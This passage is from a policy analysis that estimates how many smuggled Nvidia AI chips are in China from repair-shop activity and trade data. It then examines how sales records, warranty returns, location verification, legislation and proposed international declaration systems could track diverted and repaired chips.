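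Customs records offer a check that depends much less on reporters finding dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for around 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause. For example, if Malaysian servers pass through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record them as exports to Hong Kong while China records them as imports from Malaysia.

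#### Evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI's estimate may be too low. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a report that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into the country. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, including the model that the Shenzhen shops mainly repair.

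That one network would have moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Adding its 240,000 chips to Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 could count some chips twice, because the estimate already allows for undiscovered smuggling. But if the report is right and the network barely overlaps with the listed cases, the known cases would total nearly 400,000 chips. The central estimate would then be right only if investigators and journalists had found about 85 percent of all smuggling, which seems unlikely.

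Other news suggests a lower total. Grunewald reports that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips it could not find in 2025. Without Megaspeed, the rough estimate from diversion cases falls by about 30 percent. Grunewald also says it is unclear how many of the network's 240,000 chips were among Megaspeed's purchases.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", Tom's Hardware reported. On a global scale, that is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's computing capacity. The same chips would make up around a third of China's capacity.

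### Working backward from 466,000 chips

The formula can also estimate repairs from a stock figure taken from another source. At a 9 percent failure rate, Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips implies about 42,000 failures a year. That is between the 8,400 repairs that two firms can handle and the 72,000 that a dozen large ones could, so the estimate fits the reported size of the repair trade.

Unfortunately, so do many other estimates:

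| Smuggled chips | Failures a year at 9% |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 211,000 (Epoch AI, lower end) | 19,000 |
| 310,000 (mid-2025, from Epoch AI's central figures) | 28,000 |
| 466,000 (Epoch AI, central estimate) | 42,000 |
| 1.09 million (Epoch AI, upper end) | 98,000 |

The 310,000 figure is the fairest comparison because Reuters described the shops as they were in July 2025. But even the extremes are hard to rule out. With only 100,000 smuggled chips, the shops would be short of work or would repair more legal chips. With more than a million, large owners might handle most failures themselves. A failure rate of 3 percent would lower the 42,000 figure to 14,000, and a rate of 27 percent would raise it to 126,000.

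Repairs are much better evidence that smuggled chips are in China than of how many there are. A business that mainly repairs H100s needs smuggled ones to work on. The low column of the earlier table, where every input is chosen to make the stock small, still gives 12,500 chips. If the two firms that spoke to Reuters were the only ones in the country and half their jobs were on lawful chips, the estimate could fall to about 4,000 at the highest failure rate. That is still far more than the 56 chips in the university contracts, and too many for a few researchers to have carried home in their luggage.

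Repairs also show that owners are using their chips. A chip in a warehouse rarely breaks, and hardly anyone would pay 10,000 yuan to fix one they didn't need. Sales data can't show this, because the buyers may be dealers who hoard chips. ChinaTalk wondered how much of the smuggled computing power was usable without Nvidia's service. The fact that customers pay for repairs suggests that at least some of it is.

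The other estimates count arrivals without subtracting chips that have since failed. ChinaTalk says this explicitly. At a 9 percent failure rate with no repairs, about 7 percent of the chips smuggled in during 2024 and 2025 would have failed by the end of 2025, assuming they arrived on average in the middle of each year. At 35 percent, about a quarter would have failed. Repair reduces the losses in both cases, so estimates of arrivals are closer to the number of working chips when repair shops are good.

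### Which data would narrow the range

Monthly repair counts from the same few shops could show whether the smuggled stock is growing, unlike a single figure from July 2025, because many of the unknowns would stay roughly constant. If a shop consistently received 20 percent of local failures, the missing 80 percent would not affect the trend. An increase in repairs could still come from more smuggled chips, older chips, or higher prices that make owners repair what they once threw away. Separate counts for each chip model would help to distinguish these causes. A rise in A100 repairs, for instance, would point to age or prices, since smugglers now have little reason to bring in many more A100s. The first regular B200 repairs would show that those chips were in use and had begun to fail.

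The most useful number to ask a repairer for may be the ratio of H100s to H800s. The two are nearly the same hardware, and ChinaTalk has a fairly firm estimate of 116,000 lawfully imported H800s. If both models fail equally often and their owners are equally likely to use a shop, the unknown failure rate cancels out:

number of H100s = 116,000 × (H100 repairs / H800 repairs)

If a shop repaired two H100s for every H800, that would suggest there are about 230,000 H100s in China. The estimate wouldn't depend on how busy the shop was, and the owner could share the ratio without revealing how much business it had. The estimate would be too high if the H800s belong mainly to large internet companies that do their own repairs, and too low if the H800s fail more often because they are older. But these errors are probably smaller than the ninefold uncertainty in the failure rate.

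Maintenance records from one Chinese operator with several thousand chips would help even more. They would show how many chips the operator had, how old they were, how many failed and where the failed ones went for repair. Researchers could use these records to replace the guesses for f and g, at least for operators of that size. They would still need actual job counts from the repair shops, especially the ten or so that have never given a figure.

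Researchers could estimate the stock from repaired chips' serial numbers without knowing the failure rate. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If shops repaired 5,000 different smuggled chips in one year and 4,000 in the next, and 80 chips appeared in both years, the estimate would be 5,000 × 4,000 / 80, or 250,000. This would probably be too low, because a repaired chip is more likely than others to break again and its owner already knows where to take it. It would also miss fleets whose owners never use outside shops, and those fleets may be the largest.

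## What Nvidia and server makers can see of a diverted chip

Every H100 module leaves the factory with a serial number, so Nvidia has a full list of the chips it has made. It knows much less about where they are. Server makers and resellers know who bought from them, but once a smuggler has taken a chip to China, none of these companies normally hears of it again.

### One chip's record from factory to repair bench

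Suppose a server maker builds an H100 into an eight-chip server in early 2024. The sales documents name a company in Malaysia as the user, but a year later the server is running in Shenzhen. The table traces the chip's records. It is based on the sales channels that Avellar and Grunewald describe and on ordinary commercial practice.

| Step | Who holds a record | What it contains | When it stops being true |
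|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Nvidia | Serial number, the processor's built-in identity, test results | When a repairer moves the processor to another board |
| Sale to a server maker | Nvidia, server maker | Which modules Nvidia shipped and which server each went into | When someone moves the module to another server |
| Sale to a distributor | Server maker, distributor | The server's serial number, price and delivery address | When the distributor ships the server onward |
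| Sale to a reseller | Distributor, reseller | The same details, and often the intended customer | When the reseller supplies someone else |
| Delivery to the declared user | Reseller, sometimes also the server maker and the US government | The user's name, address and stated purpose | When the server leaves, or from the start if the user is a front |
| Diversion | Smuggler, Chinese buyer | The real price and destination | When the buyer resells the server |
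| Failure | Chinese operator | Error log and date | When the chip works again |
| Gray-market repair | Repair shop | Customer, fault and new parts | When the chip fails again or changes hands |

Many chips skip some of these steps because the customer buys directly from Nvidia or from a server maker such as Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or Super Micro. The longer route is harder to follow. A few large distributors, including Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, supply many small resellers around the world.

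The most important entry is the declared user. It becomes false the day the server leaves Malaysia, but nothing in Nvidia's files changes. Diversion creates new records, such as the Chinese buyer's receipt and later the repair shop's job ticket, but the people who hold them have no reason to share them with an American company.

Repair can make even the factory record wrong. The printed serial number belongs to the board, while the processor has its own cryptographic key. If a shop moves a working processor package onto a donor board, the finished module has that board's serial number and the transplanted processor's key. Nvidia may have listed either part as scrap. A salvaged factory reject may have no sales record.

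### Sales records and the Gigabyte rack

Sales records are most useful once someone has found a chip. An investigator who can read the serial number on a server in Shenzhen can ask its maker which customer bought it. But the maker can't tell from its list of serial numbers which servers are now in China.

*Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) describes a case from late 2026 in which banned racks of Blackwell chips turned up in a Chinese data center. Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300s, the successor to the GB200, from China to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker that built it. Gigabyte's records should show who first bought the rack, but the trace doesn't show that Gigabyte knew where it was going.

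The rack could be traced only after someone had found it, and it was easier to trace than most smuggled chips because it was new and still in one piece. An H100 that dealers have sold three times and that now sits in a different server would be harder to trace. Each further step requires records from another company, often a foreign one. Avellar and Grunewald think such tracing may be impractical without formal cooperation between the governments involved.

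The US government's records have similar gaps. Exporters list quantities and end users in license applications and export filings, but the general record-keeping rules don't require anyone to log which chips are on a site. The exception is the Data Center Validated End User program, which approves certain foreign operators in advance and requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A server assembled in Taiwan and sent straight to Malaysia may never pass through a US port, so there may be no US export filing.

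Sales records can help trace an H100 already in China even if the chip has never been online. After a repair with donor parts, though, the label may lead investigators to the buyer of the board instead of the buyer of the processor. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that people can forge serial numbers. They suggest checking the labels first, then powering on the chip and using its built-in key to verify its identity.

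### What missing warranty returns reveal

When an honest owner sends back a broken module, the seller learns its serial number and usually where it was running. The owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen doesn't send it back, because US law bars Nvidia from knowingly servicing it and the owner doesn't want to be found. Chips that never fail aren't sent back either, so the seller can't tell a broken smuggled chip from one that still works.

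With a large customer, the absence of returns is more informative. If N chips fail independently at a yearly rate f, the chance of seeing no failure in t years is exp(−fNt). Over a three-year warranty, that gives:

| Chips sold to one customer | Chance of no return at 0.45% a year (Delta) | Chance of no return at 9% a year (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 12% |
| 100 | 26% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 700,000 | Practically zero |

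A customer with a single server could easily go three years without a claim. One with 1,000 chips running would almost certainly make some, even at Delta's low failure rate. If it made none, the seller would have good reason to ask whether the chips were still there. But they might be in storage, or the customer might have its own spares and repair staff.

A buyer that diverts only some of its chips is harder to spot. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 chips and sends 600 to China. If 9 percent fail each year, the 400 it kept would produce about 36 returns a year, instead of the 90 expected from all 1,000. The seller would calculate a failure rate of 3.6 percent, which would not stand out because published rates vary widely.

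Nvidia may also not learn which customer made a warranty claim. The owner of a Dell server normally goes to Dell, which may replace the module and deal with Nvidia later. Dell then knows the customer, but Nvidia may know only that Dell had a bad module. The warranty on an H100 sold in early 2024 ends in early 2027, after which Nvidia can't learn anything from a lack of returns.

Returns could even point to the wrong country. Vinci Chow's suppliers in Hong Kong expected to swap faulty plug-in cards across borders. If one of them claimed on the manufacturer's warranty in another country, Nvidia would record the failure there, although the card had been running in Hong Kong. No such case is known, and Nvidia might be able to detect one from the card's serial number.

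### Checks on customers

Sellers have their best chance of stopping a diversion before they ship anything. Exporters' know-your-customer checks mostly involve collecting documents to confirm that the buyer isn't a front for a restricted company. US guidance also tells exporters to look for orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment that wouldn't suit the declared site. A company may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

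Avellar and Grunewald recommend stricter checks in high-risk cases, including automated searches of corporate filings for hidden owners. They rate these checks as moderately effective, and only before the sale. A buyer that was honest at the time of sale can still resell its servers later.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the check catches a larger share of diverters. Suppose one customer in 20 diverts chips, and a document check exposes one diverter in ten without ever accusing an honest buyer. A customer that passes has a 4.5 percent chance of being a diverter, compared with 5 percent before the check. If the check exposed eight diverters in ten, the chance would fall to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why properly completed forms are weak evidence that the chips were not diverted.

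*Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a July 2026 report that Nvidia had sharply cut the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its chips, after pressure from Washington. According to the report, Nvidia had sent inspectors and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine.

The cut is evidence that Nvidia can influence who gets its chips even when other companies make the final sale. It should make new smuggling harder. Prices for B300 servers in China rose most steeply shortly afterward, though other enforcement was tightening too. The cut did nothing about the H100s that earlier customers had already passed on.

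### Site visits, Super Micro and Megaspeed

An on-site inspection can catch a diversion that the paperwork misses, but only if the inspectors see the real machines. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors charged three people, including an executive and another senior employee. The prosecutors allege that the scheme convinced inspectors that servers already in China were still at the declared site. If so, a record that had been false for some time also passed an inspection.

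Avellar and Grunewald still rate inspections as highly effective despite this case, but say inspectors should check that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and verify the identity of the staff who meet them. Visits are expensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is short of money and modern technology, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest keeping visits for high-risk exports.

An inspector can sometimes check a company's chip purchases against a building's power supply, without a list of serial numbers. If a company has bought 10,000 H100s, the modules can draw 7 megawatts at full load, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling, so a building with a 1-megawatt connection can't be running them all.

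Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could count at its sites. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the missing chips had roughly the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Mollman, Jensen Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that concerns had come up during inspections because Megaspeed seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

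Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could be in transit, in storage or at a site the inspectors didn't know about. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had found nearly all the missing chips. Outsiders would need serial numbers and locations to check that. Even a full count would show only where the chips are now, not where they have been, because a company that knows an inspector is looking for missing servers may be able to bring some back.

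At Megaspeed, comparing imports with a physical count revealed a problem. In the Super Micro case, the alleged deception was meant to make the count match the expected number. Neither check would find an H100 in Shenzhen, because Nvidia's inspectors visit only the customers it knows about.

### Drivers and downloads

Running an H100 requires Nvidia's driver, which the company offers free on its website. The site can log a download and the internet address that requested it. But one copy can serve thousands of chips, and an operator can get the file from someone else.

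A driver download from Shenzhen isn't suspicious, because the H20s and older chips that Chinese buyers imported lawfully need drivers too. Nvidia could block downloads from Chinese addresses, but that would inconvenience these lawful customers far more than the smugglers.

Activation records for some paid software are more useful for tracing a card. H100 plug-in cards come with a subscription to Nvidia's AI Enterprise package, which the buyer activates with the card's serial number. If someone in China activated a card that Nvidia had sold to a firm in Malaysia, the mismatch would be worth investigating. But the card works without the subscription, so an owner who wants to avoid detection can skip activation.

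Telemetry would reveal more. This is operating data, such as temperatures and error counts, that software sends to a remote server. An H100 produces plenty of this data, but it normally stays with the operator. The driver and the diagnostic tools that repairers use work without an internet connection, so a chip can run for years, fail, be repaired and return to service without sending Nvidia anything.

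### How response time limits distance

A location check uses a chip's own replies to estimate where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

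No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. The signal has to go there and back, which gives:

distance ≤ signal speed × response time / 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance by fiber. The limit for any technology is 150 kilometers, based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

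Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Singapore, where there is a landmark. A signal's round trip between the landmark and Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, or 17 in a vacuum. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometers of the landmark even at the vacuum speed, so it can't be in Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 kilometers away by fiber or across the street on a congested network. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also adds to the total. The method can show that a chip is close to where it should be, but it can show that a chip is in China only if a landmark close to the chip gets a quick reply.

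The check also has trouble near borders. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are only about 30 kilometers apart, which changes the response time by around 0.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily hide that difference. The check might therefore fail to show whether the licensed H200s held up in Hong Kong had been moved to Shenzhen. Any still in their boxes couldn't reply at all, because the check works only when a chip is running and connected to a network.

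The technology isn't expensive. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The firmware estimate is close to the price sellers in mainland China were asking for one server with eight H200s in October 2026. Developers have already built a basic version of the technology for the H100.

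Determined owners can evade location checks, but Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective, because a check can be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. They recommend a central register of where each chip is supposed to be and a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers who chose to install it could monitor their chips' performance across several data centers, and the data could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

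Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a location check based on how quickly chips communicate with its servers. The check was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. The H100 prototype suggests that older Hopper chips could support at least a simple version, but their owners would have to install the software.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said in a press release that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out GPUs. They can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters called the wider compliance program a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

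The requirement targets a real weakness, since Megaspeed was a cloud company of this type, but it doesn't cover a university or a manufacturer that buys servers for its own use. Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

For chips that do have to report, the tool solves the main problem with using warranty returns to detect diversion. A seller expects most chips never to come back, so it learns nothing when one doesn't. But if every chip on a list must report each day, it is clear within a day when one stops.

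When a chip stops reporting, someone still has to find out why. At a 9 percent failure rate, breakdowns alone would stop about 9,000 of 100,000 chips from reporting each year, or about 25 a day. At Delta's rate, it would be about 450 a year. Many of these chips would soon reach the seller as warranty returns, which would explain why they stopped. If a chip was not returned, an inspector could ask about it by serial number.

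None of this applies to the H100s already in China, because their owners never agreed to install the software and have good reason not to. A Shenzhen repairer can test a module without it. An enrolled chip's built-in key could still identify the processor after a shop moved its package to a donor board, but only if someone installed the software and connected the server.

### The Chip Security Act

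The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the commerce secretary require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

As drafted, the bill could accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The strictest of these would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. A written statement from the customer would add little, because smugglers already falsify paperwork.

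The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

They never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's request for comment. Foster also supports the bill. But his account fits with Nvidia now requiring some customers to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. The basic idea seems feasible, since more than 100,000 GPUs already use such a tool. It is still unclear whether it can withstand people who want to cheat.

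In November, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defense bill. It had not become law by early December. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged the Senate that month to pass the defense bill's export-control measures without delay. He said they included legislation from several other Republicans, among them Tom Cotton, who introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act. Banks's published remarks don't name that act, so it's unclear whether he meant it.

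Even if Congress passed the act immediately, it would do little about smuggled H100s, because it applies to exports and these chips left the supply chain years ago. The US government can't make their owners install new firmware or let inspectors in. The law could make newer chips harder to smuggle, so that the unmonitored part of China's stock would gradually get older. Repair would slow that process by keeping the H100s in use.

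### The dispute over Nvidia's diligence

Nvidia's critics say the company could trace smuggled chips to their original buyers by serial number if it wanted to. It could collect the numbers from smuggled machines and stop supplying buyers whose chips kept turning up in China. General Prohibition Ten forbids knowingly buying or servicing a smuggled chip, so Nvidia would probably need the Commerce Department's permission to make test purchases. It could also use serial numbers that journalists or investigators had found.

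If one customer had supplied a tenth of all the smuggled chips in China, a random sample of 20 genuine serial numbers would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one from that customer. With 50 numbers, the chance would be over 99 percent. Real samples wouldn't be random, and some labels would be forged, but the critics are right that a small effort could expose a customer who diverted many chips. It would be much less useful if the chips came from hundreds of customers who each diverted a few.

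Nvidia's main reply is that it sells to companies that sell to other companies. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that computer manufacturers combine Nvidia's chips with other firms' components and supply data centers and cloud providers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The Intelligencer's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026) reports that he attributed smuggling to a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had never intentionally diverted its technology.

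This fairly describes the lower end of the chain, where thousands of servers pass through small resellers, but it is less convincing at the upper end. Nvidia deals directly with a limited number of server makers and could make them report which serial numbers went to which customers. It has also cut the number of authorized Asian buyers, which suggests that it has power over companies further down the chain too.

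In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government. He pointed to Fleet Intelligence, a new chief compliance officer, a new vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Most of these measures are recent. They may improve Nvidia's oversight from now on, but they don't address the charge that it should have acted sooner.

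In the statement, Huang also denied, to the best of his belief, that Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to anyone "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That could be true even if many customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia didn't believe they were. US law requires more than that, because warning signs create a duty to inquire.

Senators from both parties pressed Huang on what he knew. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She challenged his past statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China. The Intelligencer reported that Nvidia's general counsel had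 given contradictory testimony the day before.

Huang may have been sincere, but Nvidia's statement that it had found no evidence of diversion was very weak evidence that none had occurred, because most of its records would have looked the same whether or not the chips had moved. The sales file still listed the Malaysian buyer, and no warranty claim came from Shenzhen. To learn more, Nvidia had to visit sites or examine smuggled machines. Its inspectors noticed something odd when they visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

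A Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia about Megaspeed, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The letters may help to settle the matter. If the department gave a specific warning and Nvidia kept selling, the complexity of the supply chain would be a poor excuse. Without such a warning, the government would have to explain why it had expected a chipmaker to notice what its own export officers had missed.

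## How a declaration system could account for repaired chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare their AI chips, with the first lists due in January 2027. The American list would probably put the H100 that went from Malaysia to Shenzhen in the wrong place. If the list drew on Nvidia's sales records, it would show the chip at the Malaysian company named in 2024. The Chinese list would probably omit the chip, since it would appear there only if the owner reported it or officials found it.

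The owner of a smuggled chip has several reasons not to report it. The serial number could lead American investigators to the supplier, who may be the owner's only source of more chips. The agreement might also restrict how the owner uses the chip. BNN Bloomberg reported that tenders show the Chinese government and military have bought banned Nvidia chips. Beijing would compile the list, and it might leave out its own chips even if it made private companies report theirs.

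If the owner does report the chip, it counts twice, once in Malaysia and once in China, until someone matches the serial numbers. A repair that moves the processor to a donor board can prevent the match, because the module then carries that board's serial number.

Officials who don't know when chips fail may assume they last five years. The Malaysian entry would then expire in early 2029, and the H100 would no longer be on anyone's list, although it might still be running in Shenzhen after two repairs.

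### What a five-year retirement rule does to the count

Suppose a country receives 20,000 chips every January 1 and removes each one from its inventory after five full years. The table shows the count each December 31, calculated using the survival formula with a 9 percent yearly failure rate.

| End of year | Inventory | Working, no repair | Working, 80% of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 58,000 |
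| 5 | 100,000 | 77,000 | 95,000 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 109,000 | 148,000 |

The inventory is too high for the first five years because it ignores failures. After that it stays at 100,000 while the true number keeps growing. In year eight it is 48,000 chips too low with repair, almost a third of the true total, compared with only 9,000 too low without repair.

Nobody has shown that shops can keep H100s running for eight years, so the last figure may be too high. But even if chips over five years old failed at 35 percent a year, and shops fixed only 60 percent of those failures, about 136,000 would still be working.

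People who design agreements assume that chips have short lives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft US-China treaty, proposes looser rules for selling chips than for selling chipmaking equipment, partly because chips last "typically only a few years". Its inventory rules are more careful, and a chip does not come off the inventory because of its age.

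### What published proposals say about existing chips

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register lists locations and, where available, serial numbers, and countries update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips count as working until an international body certifies their destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell their parts without that body's permission.

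Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also want to locate existing chips and move them into fewer buildings. Countries would report their AI data centers, inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips. Owners would update a central registry after each sale. Scher and Thiergart think the registry could be ready in less than a year if there were political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. They also expect a difficult start, because millions of chips already exist and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally.

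*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that officials verify the decommissioning of any chip declared inoperable or obsolete, much as they do with chemical or nuclear materials, so that nobody can quietly resell it. Sellers would need licenses, and companies with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Sending a module to a repair shop would presumably count as a relocation.

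*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 possible mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. Physical inspection is ready now, and a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction could be ready soon. Ansari argues that security features don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence such as an inconsistency in the registry. But an honest repair can leave the same evidence, for example when a repairer moves a processor to another chip's board without recording the swap.

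None of these provisions mentions independent repair shops. The draft treaty comes closest, because its salvage rule would cover donor parts. Avellar and Grunewald discuss replacing broken chips, but only as routine work inside data centers. Two other proposals would create registries, but neither includes reports from repairers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers and suppliers report production and sales.

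The proposals differ on how easily inspectors could find undeclared chips. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from others. Their doubt seems right for the fleets that matter most to repair shops, because the modules in a fleet of 300 H100s draw about 210 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

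Some proposed security hardware would also make repair harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed box around a chip or server, with a second processor inside to monitor what the chip does. Opening the box would destroy the chip, so a technician could fix a burnt power stage only if the designers had provided a safe way in. China may not want such boxes if Americans make them. Its internet regulator has labeled some US graphics products a security risk and asked about possible backdoors, according to GamersNexus.

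### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security create a central register of chip owners and pick serial numbers from it at random. The owner of each selected chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner in Malaysia who had sent the chip to Shenzhen would struggle to get it back in time. The bureau could lend a replacement while it checked the chip, to limit disruption.

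They rate the method as highly effective and expect it to add only a small fraction to the work of replacing failed chips, which they put at 0.45 percent of a fleet each year. For an owner of 1,000 chips, that would mean about one request a year on top of four or five ordinary replacements. The chance of catching a diversion depends on how many chips are gone:

| Requests to an owner of 1,000 chips | 600 diverted | 50 diverted |
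|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 45 | Practically certain | About 90% |

A few requests would therefore expose a customer that had diverted most of its chips. To catch one that had diverted 5 percent, officials would need about ten times as many requests as there are routine replacements, so the requests would no longer be comparable to ordinary maintenance.

A dishonest owner could also explain a missing chip by saying that it failed and went to a scrap dealer. The claim would be plausible, because at a 9 percent annual failure rate, about one chip in six would fail within two years. Verified decommissioning would solve this problem by requiring the owner to show a certificate.

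Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could send in a replica or put the requested chip's serial number on a different chip. A skilled repairer could make a more convincing fake by mounting another processor on the requested chip's real board. The label would be genuine, so only the processor's built-in key would reveal the swap.

For the H100 in Shenzhen, the request would go to the Malaysian buyer. If the buyer couldn't produce the chip, officials would know that something was wrong but not where the chip was. The United States and China could check each other's declarations the same way, with requested chips delivered to a site that both accept, but each could request only chips on the other's list.

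The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Because undeclared chips also break, repair shops could provide such information about AI chips.

### Registering repair shops

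Five measures could bring repair into a declaration system. The table shows who would have to cooperate and which ideas come from published proposals.

| Measure | Who must cooperate | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Register repairers and have them report serial numbers | Repair shops, Chinese regulators | Original analysis, extending the proposed registries of sellers |
| Track scrap and donor parts | Data centers, scrap dealers, repair shops, Nvidia | Hendrycks and colleagues; the draft treaty |
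| Offer an amnesty for smuggled chips | Both governments, chip owners | Original analysis |
| Check repair records against the declaration | Repair shops, an auditor both governments accept | Original analysis |
| Interview technicians and protect those who report | Technicians, both governments | Several proposals, though none names repair technicians |

China would have to impose registration, since Chinese repair shops have little reason to obey an American rule. Each shop would report the module's serial number and the processor's identity, which it could read during the load test. Only around a dozen repair firms are known, so overseeing registration would not take many officials.

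The reports would cover only a sample of the chips in China. If 9 percent of chips fail each year and 40 percent of failures reach an outside shop, which is a guess, a particular chip has about a one in six chance of appearing in a report within five years. But an owner of 300 chips would send about 11 a year to outside shops, so officials would soon learn that the fleet existed, even if they never saw most of it.

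Owners could avoid having registered shops report their repairs by hiring their own technicians or finding an unregistered shop. Registration might even leave outsiders knowing less than they do now. Shops now advertise openly, but under General Prohibition Ten their reports could list their own offences. If American officials used the reports to blacklist shops, the trade would probably start operating in secret.

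For such a rule to work, the United States would therefore have to promise not to use the reports against repairers. It would also want some assurance that China was passing on every report, because Chinese officials could remove the serial numbers of military chips and the remaining list would still look complete.

### Tracking scrap and donor parts

In the earlier example, a shop turned ten dead H100 modules into seven working ones. An inventory that had removed all ten would now be seven chips short. Under the draft treaty's rule, all ten would stay on the list until someone certified their destruction, so the count would be three too high. Overcounting is safer than undercounting in an agreement meant to limit computing power, and the owner can correct the count by handing over the three dead modules.

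A declaration system should track the package, which contains the chip's cryptographic key and which no repair shop can make, because nobody could track every capacitor and power component. If inspectors destroyed dead packages, they could safely let shops keep the boards for spare parts. The draft treaty's salvage rule would cover the boards too, unless the international body made an exception. Covering them would make legal repair harder and give owners a reason to hide broken chips.

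Nvidia would have to account for factory rejects and dead modules returned under warranty. Otherwise, a good package from either source could be used in a working chip that isn't on any list. The system would still miss modules that were never declared, and repairers could keep using parts from some to fix others.

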